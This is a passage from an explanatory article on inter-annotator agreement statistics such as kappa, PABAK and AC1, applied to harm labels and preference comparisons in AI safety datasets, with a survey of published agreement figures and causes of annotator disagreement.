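*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two paradoxes. One is the prevalence effect. The other is that kappa can be higher when annotators differ more in how often they use a label. This is why Cleo and Dev had the same kappa as Ana and Ben, although they agreed on fewer prompts.

Statisticians have proposed coefficients that avoid these effects. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced an adjusted kappa in *Bias, prevalence and kappa* (1993), usually abbreviated to PABAK. It sets expected agreement at one divided by the number of labels, as the older coefficient S does. For two labels:

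PABAK = 2 × p_o − 1

This gives 0.84 for both of Eva and Finn's sets. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that AI models give to Indian users, reports PABAK instead of Cohen's kappa because its validators found nearly all the translations acceptable.

Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, presents an alternative called AC1, which keeps the form of kappa but changes the expected agreement:

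p_e = 2 × q × (1 − q)

Here q is the average share of labels that are "harmful". In the ordinary set q is 0.06, so p_e is 0.113 and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. In the balanced set AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa. AC1 therefore ranks the two sets in the opposite order to kappa. Its p_e, 2 × q × (1 − q), is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool differ, which shrinks as one label becomes more common than the other. Gwet argues that the estimate of chance agreement should fall when labels are heavily concentrated in one category, whereas kappa's estimate rises.

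Gwet supports this with a calculation in which two annotators each recognise 90% of harmful prompts and 90% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time, however rare harmful prompts are. When half the prompts are harmful, kappa and AC1 are both 0.64. When 1% are harmful, kappa falls to 0.07 and AC1 rises to 0.78. The annotators are just as skilled as before, so Gwet sees the fall in kappa as a defect.

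But if these annotators labelled 1,000 prompts, ten of them harmful, each would flag nine of the harmful prompts and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Of one annotator's 108 flags, the other would confirm about 18. A filter trained on those flags would be trained mostly on false alarms. AC1 summarizes reasonably well how good the annotators are, but kappa is a better guide to whether their flags can be relied on.

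*The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter* (Vach, 2005) gives the main reply to the paradox, arguing that the purpose of kappa is to adjust for expected agreement. Lu and colleagues interpret their own zeros similarly, writing that "agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions". In Eva and Finn's ordinary set, for example, Finn flagged only two of the six prompts that Eva flagged.

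PABAK and AC1 can even rise when an annotator stops reading. Suppose that someone who clicks "safe" on every prompt replaces Finn for the ordinary set:

| | Eva and Finn | Eva and the clicker |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.00 |

A kappa near zero doesn't prove that annotators were careless, or that they agree poorly on a rare label. The annotators who checked the 200 pairs in *PairPref* had only one possible exception to agree about, so we can't tell from the data whether they would recognise exceptions reliably.

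In a companion paper of 1990, Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement on each label separately. For "harmful", this is twice the number of prompts that both annotators labelled "harmful", divided by the total number of "harmful" labels from both annotators. In the ordinary set, agreement is 4/12, or 0.33, for "harmful" and 180/188, or 0.96, for "safe". In the balanced set, both figures are 0.92. These numbers are easier to interpret than the adjusted coefficients because they show directly that the problem lies with the harmful prompts.

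### Why preference comparisons behave differently

The prevalence effect practically disappears when annotators compare two responses in shuffled order without ties, because expected agreement is then about 0.5 and kappa is about 2 × p_o − 1. The balance between left and right doesn't have to be perfect for this shortcut to work. If both annotators choose the left response with frequency 0.5 + d, expected agreement is:

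p_e = (0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d²

When annotators compare two responses and choose each side about equally often, chance agreement is close to 0.5. Even if two annotators each chose the left response 55% of the time, it would be only 0.505. Kappa is therefore almost the same as PABAK, which is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it only puts raw agreement on a different scale. Agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26.

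With harm flags, the frequencies of "safe" and "harmful" depend on the prompts and on how strict the annotators are, so a raw agreement of 92% could go with almost any kappa from slightly below zero to 0.84.

The same votes can produce a high or low kappa, depending on how the analyst records them. Suppose Eva and Finn compare 100 pairs in which one response complies and the other refuses. They both prefer the compliant response 90 times and the refusal twice, and they disagree on the other eight. If the analyst records their choices as "left" and "right", kappa is about 0.84. If the analyst records them as "comply" and "refuse", kappa is 0.29. The higher figure means they pick the same response far more often than they would by choosing at random. The lower one means they don't agree much about when a refusal is better, which may be what a developer wants to learn from sensitive prompts.

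### Where the bands and thresholds come from

Many papers describe their kappas with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", which come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Values up to 0.20 are slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

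The thresholds of 0.667 and 0.80 come from content analysis. In a 1980 textbook, Krippendorff reported that researchers in the field generally considered values above 0.8 good and drew only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. One reason for a threshold around 0.7 was that analysts often couldn't find associations between two variables if the labels for both were less reliable than that. In 1996, Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* brought these thresholds into research on language, together with Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on the intended use of the labels. The caveat has had less influence than the thresholds. By 2004, Krippendorff was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

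Fleiss had a third scale, under which anything below 0.40 is poor and anything above 0.75 is excellent. The verdict on a kappa therefore depends on whose scale the reader uses:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Fleiss | Krippendorff (1980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | Fair | Poor | Too low |
| 0.46 | Moderate | Fair to good | Too low |
| 0.72 | Substantial | Fair to good | Tentative conclusions only |
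| 0.84 | Almost perfect | Excellent | Good |

Eva and Finn's two sets are in the top and bottom rows, although they agreed on 92% of the prompts in both.

Some researchers also apply the Landis–Koch bands to statistics other than kappa. *RupeeBias* describes its PABAK values as "almost perfect". Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, had two annotators for each of 38 languages check translated prompts and responses, some of them about illegal activities. They describe a mean kappa of 0.725 and a raw agreement of 90.2% as "Substantial" to "Almost Perfect", but the bands were never meant for raw percentages. They also treat an AC1 of 0.884 as a correction to kappa, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable and that the bands are inappropriate for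 AC1.

#### A cut-off of 0.6

A kappa of 0.6 is a common cut-off for acceptable agreement, probably because Landis and Koch's "substantial" band starts there. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), an article in a nursing journal, treats anything above 0.6 as high agreement. There is little reason to apply this cut-off to subjective preferences.

The same kappa value can require different levels of raw agreement on different tasks. A kappa of 0.6 requires 80% agreement for shuffled comparisons without ties, but 95.5% for harm flags with the label frequencies in Eva and Finn's ordinary set.

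A more serious problem is that careful annotators can get a low kappa because their values differ. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every comparison a quarter of people prefer the response the others reject. Two people drawn at random will agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, so kappa will be 0.25. Better instructions could raise it only by telling the minority to record something other than their own preference. For kappa to reach 0.6, the minority could be no larger than about 11%. A developer who insisted on 0.6 would therefore have to discard prompts where opinion is more evenly divided, or recruit annotators who think alike.

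Kappa also does not predict very well whether a model will learn from the labels. In simulations for *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta found that models could learn successfully from very noisy labels if the disagreements were random. Labels with high agreement could cause more trouble if the remaining disagreements followed a pattern, because a model can learn the pattern too. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace universal cut-offs with a benchmark obtained by repeating the labelling. For preference labels, this benchmark would at least show how much agreement was achievable on the task.

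### One annotator or the average of five

Kappa normally describes how well one annotator's label matches another's. If developers combine several labels for each item, they also need to know how repeatable the combined label is, because an average of five noisy labels can be fairly stable.

The usual way to estimate this is the Spearman–Brown formula:

R_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one annotator's labels, k is the number of annotators whose labels go into the average, and R_k is the reliability of that average. A kappa of 0.30 can serve as r, since kappa is approximately an intraclass correlation. With five annotators:

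R_5 = 5 × 0.30 / (1 + 4 × 0.30) = 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68

If five more people labelled the same items, their average labels should correlate at about 0.68 with those of the first five. The correlation would be 0.56 with three annotators in each group and 0.81 with ten.

Both 0.30 and 0.68 are correct, but for different datasets. The first applies when each item in the training data has one label, as most InstructGPT comparisons did, and the second when the developer trains on the average of five labels. James makes the same distinction for the intraclass correlation, which has separate versions for single and averaged ratings, and points to Wong and Paritosh's "k-rater reliability" (2022) as a measure of how stable combined labels are. A paper that reports only the agreement between individuals will make its combined labels look less reliable than they are.

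The formula assumes that each annotator's label is a shared signal plus an error, and that different annotators' errors are unrelated. If one person hastily rates a prompt too high, another person's haste is as likely to lower the average as to raise it, so the errors gradually cancel out.

This assumption fails when annotators form camps whose members share a view, because members of a camp then depart from the average rating in the same direction. Suppose three of the five annotators belong to one camp and two to another. Annotators in the same camp give identical harm ratings, and ratings from different camps have a correlation of −0.17. Four of the ten pairs of annotators then have a correlation of 1 and six have −0.17, so the average correlation is 0.30, the same as before.

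The formula would again predict a reliability of 0.68 for the average. But if five new annotators had the same mix of camps, they would reproduce the averages exactly, and the correlation would be 1. If all five came from the smaller camp, it would be only 0.45. The correlation depends on whom the developer recruits, and hiring a hundred people from the same source wouldn't change that.

A stable average can also be far from every annotator's rating. If half of the annotators rate a prompt 20 for harmfulness and half rate it 80, the average will settle near 50 as the panel grows. A reliability of 0.30 can result from this kind of split or from random error, and telling them apart takes other evidence, such as having the same annotators rate the prompts again.

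### What a report should contain

A single kappa leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. James cites Klie and colleagues' (2024) review of 591 language datasets, which found that many papers report kappa-type statistics without accounting for uneven label frequencies or sample size.

Raw agreement and label frequencies are the easiest additions to a reported kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which treats AI models as annotators, reports raw agreement next to Krippendorff's alpha because the answer to some of its safety questions is almost always "no". For two annotators and two labels, printing the four cell counts is better still, because readers can use them to calculate kappa, PABAK, AC1 and the agreement on each label.

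The report should also include a confidence interval. For Eva and Finn's ordinary set, the large-sample standard error from Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) gives an interval from −0.07 to 0.65, which ranges from no agreement beyond chance to "substantial" agreement. For the balanced set, the interval is 0.73 to 0.95. Both sets contain 100 prompts, but the ordinary one has very few that either annotator considered harmful.

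Software doesn't always calculate the confidence interval correctly. Gwet shows in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the variance formula commonly used for Fleiss' kappa, including in the statistics package SPSS, is invalid for calculating this interval. One alternative is bootstrapping, in which a program draws items from the dataset at random, with replacement, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Lu and colleagues drew 5,000 such samples for *PairPref*, keeping the two situations in each pair together because judgements about related items aren't independent. The same precaution makes sense when a dataset contains several comparisons for one prompt.

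Finally, a report should break the results down by topic. Pooling topics can hide low agreement on a small one, and it can also make agreement look high when it isn't high in any of them. Suppose that Eva and Finn's ordinary set consists of questions about household chemicals, and that they also label 100 questions about explosives. For explosives the counts are reversed, with 90 prompts that both mark harmful, 2 that both mark safe, and 4 disagreements each way. Kappa is 0.29 for each topic but 0.84 for all 200 prompts together. The pooled value is high because both annotators know that questions about explosives are usually more dangerous than questions about bleach, but they barely agree on which questions within each topic are harmful.

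Breaking results down by topic makes each sample smaller, so a developer may have to collect extra labels on rare topics to get a usable confidence interval. If the extra prompts are more often harmful than those in ordinary traffic, kappa will change for that reason alone, so the developer should report how it chose them.

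## How much do annotators agree on sensitive prompts?

Two annotators comparing the same pair of responses usually choose the same one between 60% and 77% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.2 to 0.55. They tend to agree more about whether something is harmful, with kappas mostly between 0.4 and 0.65. But most published figures cover a whole dataset, and very few cover only preference labels on sensitive prompts.

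### Early figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 percentage points). They had passed a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful responses. To check whether other people would share their preferences, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group, who produced no training data and took no screening test. This group agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening may have lowered agreement, but the groups may also have labelled different items, which could explain the difference.

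Ouyang and colleagues considered both rates quite high. They cite an earlier text summarisation project in which researchers agreed 73% of the time. But so few of the prompts were sensitive that these overall rates are weak evidence of how often annotators agreed on those.

Anthropic reported lower agreement the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers labelled about 320 comparisons from the test data and agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time. For one part of the dataset, the workers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

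Anthropic called this agreement poor, but there are reasons to treat the figure with caution. A sample of 320 has a margin of error of about five points either way. The researchers also suspected the sample was bad, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They compared their own choices with the workers', whereas OpenAI compared people within one group who had the same detailed instructions. But Anthropic had already dropped every comparison where the worker expressed only the weakest preference, and people probably disagree most about those. The 63% covers both parts of the dataset, so agreement on the red-teaming comparisons could have been higher or lower.

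### Later studies

Several later projects published agreement on preferences. *BeaverTails* (2023) is a dataset of questions and answers covering 14 categories of potential harm. Crowd workers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, then compared pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues calculated agreement for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from real users and are mostly not sensitive. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts chose between two long research reports. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why social media posts were misogynistic. Two of the researchers then scored each explanation for faithfulness to the evidence and picked the best of four.

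Other projects measured agreement on harm. In *WildGuard* (2024), three annotators judged 1,725 prompts and responses for the test set of the WildGuardMix dataset. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, compared the judgements of crowd workers, quality inspectors, managers, researchers and GPT-4. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, asked annotators whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. People, not AI models, wrote those comments, but the labelling task is similar. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations from an unusually large number of people.

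| Type of label | Study | Task | Annotators compared | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Ouyang and colleagues | Rank responses | Contractors who produced the training data | Observed agreement | 72.6% (0.45) |
| Preference | Ouyang and colleagues | Rank responses | Second group of contractors | Observed agreement | 77.3% (0.55) |
| Preference | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Choose the more helpful or more harmful response | Researchers and crowd workers | Observed agreement | 63% (0.26) |
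| Preference | *BeaverTails* | Compare helpfulness | Crowd workers | Observed agreement | 62.4% (0.25) |
| Preference | *BeaverTails* | Compare harmlessness | Crowd workers | Observed agreement | 60.9% (0.22) |
| Preference | Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Graded choice | 4 per item | Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.268 |
| Preference | Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Difference between two scores | 3 to 5 per item | Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.389 |
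| Preference | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Choose the better report | 3 experts per item | Fleiss' kappa | 0.428 |
| Preference | Crescenzi and colleagues | Choose the best explanation | 2 experts | Cohen's kappa | 0.286 (Italian), 0.333 (English) |
| Harm | *BeaverTails* | Is the answer safe? | Crowd workers | Observed agreement | 81.7% (0.63) |
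| Harm | *WildGuard* | Is the prompt harmful? | 3 per item | Fleiss' kappa | 0.55 |
| Harm | *WildGuard* | Is the response harmful? | 3 per item | Fleiss' kappa | 0.50 |
| Harm | Ji and colleagues | Inspect labels made with GPT-4's help | Pairs of groups, including GPT-4 | Observed agreement | 82.3% to 88.2% |
| Harm | Hakimi and colleagues | Is the comment anti-immigrant? | 6 per item, then 3 per item | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49, then 0.43 |
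| Harm | Aroyo and colleagues | Is the conversation safe? | Expert and majority of 104 | Observed agreement | 66% |

The values in brackets after percentages are approximate kappas. For preferences, they come from the shortcut 2 × p_o − 1, which assumes no ties. The kappa for the safety label accounts for the fact that 55% of the answers in *BeaverTails* were marked unsafe.

### Harm labels agree better than preferences

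*BeaverTails* is the only project in the table with both types of label for the same answers. Its crowd workers agreed 81.7% of the time about whether an answer was safe, but only about 61% about which of two answers was less harmful. A likely reason is that many answers are plainly safe or plainly unsafe, whereas a comparison may involve two refusals, or two sets of instructions for the same crime, which give annotators little basis for choosing. High agreement on harm flags is therefore poor evidence that preference labels on the same prompts are reliable.

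The harmlessness comparison is also the closest thing in the table to a preference label on sensitive prompts alone. Two annotators disagreed about it nearly 40% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random.

Ji and colleagues report the highest percentages in the table, but their annotators' labels weren't independent. The team knew from experience that people labelled inconsistently even after extensive training, so it showed annotators GPT-4's suggested label and analysis before they decided. Crowd workers agreed with GPT-4 slightly less often (82.3%) than with any of the human groups (83.8% to 85.1%), so they weren't simply copying it, but seeing the same suggestions could still have made the annotators' labels more alike.

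The team also returned a batch for more work if fewer than 80% of its labels passed an inspection by GPT-4, and people then inspected samples of the batches that passed. Annotators could withdraw unsuitable items, and their handbook lists high subjectivity as one reason a question might be impossible to label. These steps probably make the dataset more consistent, but they also remove some of the disagreement that an agreement figure is supposed to measure.

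Other datasets have similar filters. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out items with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored for their analysis. The *WildGuard* team also collected labels for responses to XSTest, an existing set of test prompts, and filtered those for agreement. Kappa calculated from filtered data will overstate how much annotators agree.

HelpSteer2 has a higher weighted kappa than MultiPref, and its annotators were divided on fewer items (24%, compared with 39%). Zhang and colleagues counted an item as divided if annotators preferred different responses, unless all their preferences were slight or ties. However, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 15% of HelpSteer2's items, compared with 11% of MultiPref's. The method may explain part of this difference, because MultiPref's annotators marked their preferences as significant themselves,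 whereas the researchers inferred this from scores in HelpSteer2.

### DICES and its 104 annotators per conversation

Three or four labels show only roughly how opinion on an item is divided. Aroyo and colleagues built DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) to measure this in much finer detail. They selected 350 conversations, each with no more than five turns, from about 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an undesirable or unsafe answer. Of the 350, about 22% dealt with race, 14% with politics and 10% with gender. Experts rated more than 40% as benign, mostly banter, and the rest as debatable, moderate or extreme in roughly equal numbers.

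The team recruited 123 annotators in the United States, aiming to balance age and ethnic groups. Every annotator rated all 350 conversations. The team later removed 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 annotators and 36,400 ratings.

The first question was whether the conversation was in English, comprehensible and on a familiar topic. Five sets of questions about safety followed:

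- Harmful content: could it directly facilitate serious and immediate harm to people or animals?
- Unfair bias: does it incite hatred against an individual or a group?
- Misinformation: does it contain theories that are demonstrably false or outdated?
- Political affiliation: does it engage in or downplay a controversial topic?
- Policy violations: does it raise polarising topics, or promote things such as brands, celebrities or products?

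Some of these had several parts, which made 16 safety questions in all. Annotators could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to each. The researchers then combined each annotator's answers into one label for the conversation. The label was unsafe if any answer was "Yes", unsure if there was no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", and safe if every answer was "No". Just over 60% of the resulting labels were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. If annotators had assigned labels at random at those rates, two of them would have matched about 47% of the time.

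This rule can hide disagreement. If one annotator objects to a response only for bias and another only for misinformation, both ratings get the overall label "unsafe". The annotators then count as agreeing, although they gave opposite answers to both questions.

Each conversation also has a label from an in-house trust and safety expert, which a pool of five experts verified. This label differed from the majority vote of the 104 annotators on 34% of the 350 conversations. On 30% only the expert said unsafe, and on 4% only the majority did. The researchers had tried to select equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts did call half of them unsafe, kappa between the expert and the majority would be about 0.32.

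The experts help write the company's guidelines, which cover matters many people wouldn't consider unsafe, such as promoting a brand. The lopsided split therefore doesn't show that the crowd missed dangers. The annotators may have correctly judged what bothers the public even where an expert was right about the policy.

Majority voting also exaggerates the gap. Suppose 45 of the 104 annotators (43%) call a conversation unsafe and the other 59 call it safe. The majority label is "safe", so if the expert says "unsafe", the conversation counts as a mismatch, just as it would if only five annotators had agreed with the expert.

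A smaller panel would make the label on such a conversation less predictable. A majority of three annotators drawn at random from those 104 would choose "unsafe" about 40% of the time. Aroyo and colleagues say that three to five annotators per conversation is normal, so many safety labels on divisive items may depend on which annotators were assigned.

Hakimi and colleagues found a much smaller gap between expert and crowd than DICES did. Their expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73). Agreement was 96.3% on comments where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% where it was split. The expert answered the same two narrow questions as the crowd, which may explain most of the difference.

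DICES also shows that the choice of statistic can change which group seems to agree most. Latino annotators had the highest agreement of any ethnic group on a measure of inter-annotator reliability, but white annotators had the highest by the share who chose the most popular label, a figure that isn't corrected for chance.

### Does a sensitive subject lower agreement?

The rows of the table differ in their tasks, annotators and statistics, so comparing them would be a mistake. A comparison within one dataset is safer.

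Hakimi and colleagues collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German parties and asked whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes. They used two questions because a pilot with one general question had produced a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.175. They broke down their results by topic, and some of the topics are below.

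| Topic | Comments | Observed agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal violence | 16 | 56.0% | 0.08 |
| Border control | 13 | 60.8% | 0.06 |
| Refugees and asylum | 20 | 65.0% | 0.25 |
| Islam | 10 | 68.5% | 0.15 |
| Migration policy | 48 | 72.9% | 0.51 |
| Afghanistan, Syria and Turkey | 22 | 87.3% | 0.73 |
| "Rejection rhetoric" | 12 | 91.7% | −0.03 |
| Support for the AfD | 108 | 95.1% | 0.50 |

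Hakimi and colleagues report 56% to 69% agreement on contested topics, such as criminal violence and Islam, compared with 91% to 95% on clear-cut ones, such as support for the AfD, a party that opposes immigration. Much of this gap is a prevalence effect. Individual annotators marked only 2% to 8% of the pro-AfD comments as anti-immigrant, so they would have agreed on about 90% of them by chance. Alpha for those comments is 0.50, almost the same as for migration policy, where observed agreement is 22 points lower. For "rejection rhetoric", alpha is slightly below zero despite 91.7% agreement.

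The contested topics do have low alphas, so some difference remains. But the samples are tiny, as the researchers warn. For the 16 comments about criminal violence, a rough 95% interval for observed agreement runs from 41% to 71%. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because the researchers seem to have called these topics contested based on the low agreement.

Every topic in the table is politically sensitive, including support for the AfD. Annotators could agree about comments backing the AfD without agreeing about the party itself, because they were asked whether the comments were hostile to immigrants, and expressing support for a party usually isn't.

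The research reports allow a comparison with far more items. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 across all 5,651 comparisons, with 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Assuming 50% agreement by chance, two experts chose the same report about 75% of the time for law and 67% for the arts. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* attributes the pattern to law and science being easier to verify and the arts being more subjective. The topics weren't sorted by sensitivity, and many legal questions aren't sensitive, so these figures don't test whether sensitivity affects agreement. They do show that agreement can be low on subjects that upset few people.

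Agreement was low even though the experts were well prepared. All 16 held at least a master's degree, and before starting they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of a set of practice pairs. But the choices were hard, because the researchers kept only the two best reports on each question and didn't allow ties. If they had paired good reports with bad ones, agreement would almost certainly have been higher on every topic. Agreement on sensitive prompts also depends partly on how different the two responses are.

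Crescenzi and colleagues had two experts in misogynistic language score explanations for faithfulness and choose the explanation they preferred. Their kappa for faithfulness was 0.505 in Italian and 0.454 in English. For preference, it was only 0.286 and 0.333. The posts were equally offensive in both tasks, so the subject can't account for the lower agreement on preference.

The format might account for some of it. Faithfulness had three possible scores, while the preference question had six possible answers (four explanations, "tie" and "none"), and plain kappa counts a full disagreement whenever two annotators choose different explanations, even if the explanations are nearly equal. The Italian faithfulness figure of 0.505 is also puzzling, since kappa was between 0.65 and 0.71 for every group of explanations, and pooling them shouldn't normally lower it that much. After discussing their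 disagreements, the annotators relabelled those cases and reached 0.925 in Italian and 0.702 in English, but their labels were no longer independent.

Similarly, annotators for two of the harm datasets agreed more about what a text contained than about how bad it was. In *WildGuard*, Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.50 on whether it was harmful. In the TikTok study, alpha was between 0.57 and 0.59 on whether a comment referred to immigrants, and between 0.43 and 0.49 on whether it portrayed them negatively.

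At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues first asked InstructGPT's annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. They replaced it with more specific questions, such as whether the response contained violent content.

These comparisons give little reason to think that a sensitive subject lowers agreement by itself. People agree fairly well when they can find the answer in the text, even if the text is vile. They agree less when they have to judge how harmful something is, or which of two similar responses is better. Many sensitive prompts require such judgements, but so do requests for poems and recipes. MultiPref has one of the lowest kappas in the table, and its annotators often disagreed about things like length and formatting.

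A direct test would give the same annotators sensitive and ordinary prompts, with response pairs equally close in quality, and compare the kappas. None of these studies did that. A developer who gets a kappa of 0.3 on political prompts would therefore need to calculate kappa for the same annotators on everyday prompts before blaming politics, because it may be no higher on those.

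## Why do annotators disagree about sensitive prompts?

A kappa of 0.3 on political prompts could mean that annotators have different political views or that they prefer different formatting, such as bullet points. Finding out which requires reading the disputed pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did for MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

### Ten causes of split votes

The researchers counted 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 as divided. They drew up a list of causes of disagreement from a random sample of 100 divided pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each.

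Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so agreement on the causes was measured in two ways. Cohen's kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as a match, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha with the MASI distance, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The people who assigned the causes evidently disagreed quite often, so the percentages below are rough.

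| Class | Cause | What annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Task underspecification | Which reading of the prompt to follow | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is better | 14% | 22% |
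| Response style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether a safety objection is warranted | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors | Whether a response is wrong, and how much that matters | 14% | 24% |

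Each column adds up to about 160% because many pairs had more than one cause.

One example of a safety disagreement is a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other lists some methods. An annotator who considers all physical discipline cruel will choose the first response, but one who considers a firm tug on a lead ordinary training may find it preachy.

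For "comply vs. refuse", the example is the video game about overthrowing the US government. Only 5% of MultiPref's disputed pairs had this cause.

Disagreements over which of two refusals was better were four times as common. One prompt asks why Latinos are privileged. The first response says that Latinos, like all people, have the capacity for both privilege and oppression. The second apologises and tells the user that the assumption is wrong. Two annotators might both want the model to reject the stereotype but disagree about how bluntly it should do so. A developer who saw only their votes could not distinguish this from a disagreement about whether the model should answer.

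HelpSteer2 had no disputes of this kind and none about safety. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where people tried to provoke bad behaviour, and this probably explains most of the difference.

Verbosity caused disagreement on more response pairs than any kind of refusal did. In MultiPref, verbosity and format together account for 58 percentage points in the table, compared with 45 for all four refusal causes combined. In HelpSteer2, the figures are 76 and 8. A low kappa on sensitive prompts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that annotators' values clash. Annotators could disagree about two responses on abortion simply because one is 300 words longer.

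The percentages cover all disputed pairs, and most of those pairs came from prompts that weren't sensitive, so refusals must matter more on the sensitive ones. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the annotators. If some annotators preferred a long, gentle refusal to a short, blunt one, an outsider can't easily tell whether they liked the length or the tone.

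Zhang and colleagues also criticise standard reward models for scoring these pairs about as decisively as undisputed ones.

### Prompts in the middle of the harm scale

An annotator who compares responses judges both the prompt and the model's writing. Li and colleagues avoided this in *PluriHarms* by showing annotators only prompts. They started with 5,692 prompts from a safety benchmark and had DeepSeek-V3, a language model, write eleven versions of each, from harmless (level 0.0) to plainly harmful (1.0).

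One example the researchers gave the model was about locks. At level 0.0, the user asks how a common type of lock works. At 0.5, the user wants to open a basic lock with everyday items, and at 1.0, to pick a house lock quickly, quietly and without leaving a trace. An algorithm then selected 150 prompts from the 62,612 results, aiming for 64% of them to be at levels 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers excluded eight people who failed attention checks, which left 100 annotators in the United States, each of whom had rated every prompt.

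Ratings varied most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. The researchers did not test why, but part of the explanation is probably the 0 to 100 scale, because ratings can't vary much when their average is near either end. If a prompt's average rating is m, the standard deviation can't exceed √(m × (100 − m)), which is 50 for a prompt that averages 50. The study's three obviously benign prompts averaged 6.6, where the limit is about 25, and its three obviously harmful ones averaged 92, where the limit is about 27.

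The way the prompts were written also caused disagreement. Li and colleagues instructed DeepSeek to raise the level by making a request more specific, hinting at forbidden uses, or making it likely that more people would find the request morally wrong. A prompt in the middle of that scale should bother only some people. Many of the higher-level prompts can still be read innocently, which may be why the disagreement continued up to 0.8. For example, the level 0.6 prompt in a series about firearms is a question about the most common ways people obtain guns illegally, which a journalist could ask as naturally as a buyer.

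### Who is asking, and why

The annotators in *PluriHarms* had to imagine that "someone" had sent each message to an AI assistant and received a helpful, accurate answer. They did not know who had sent it or why. Two people with the same values can give opposite labels because they imagine different senders.

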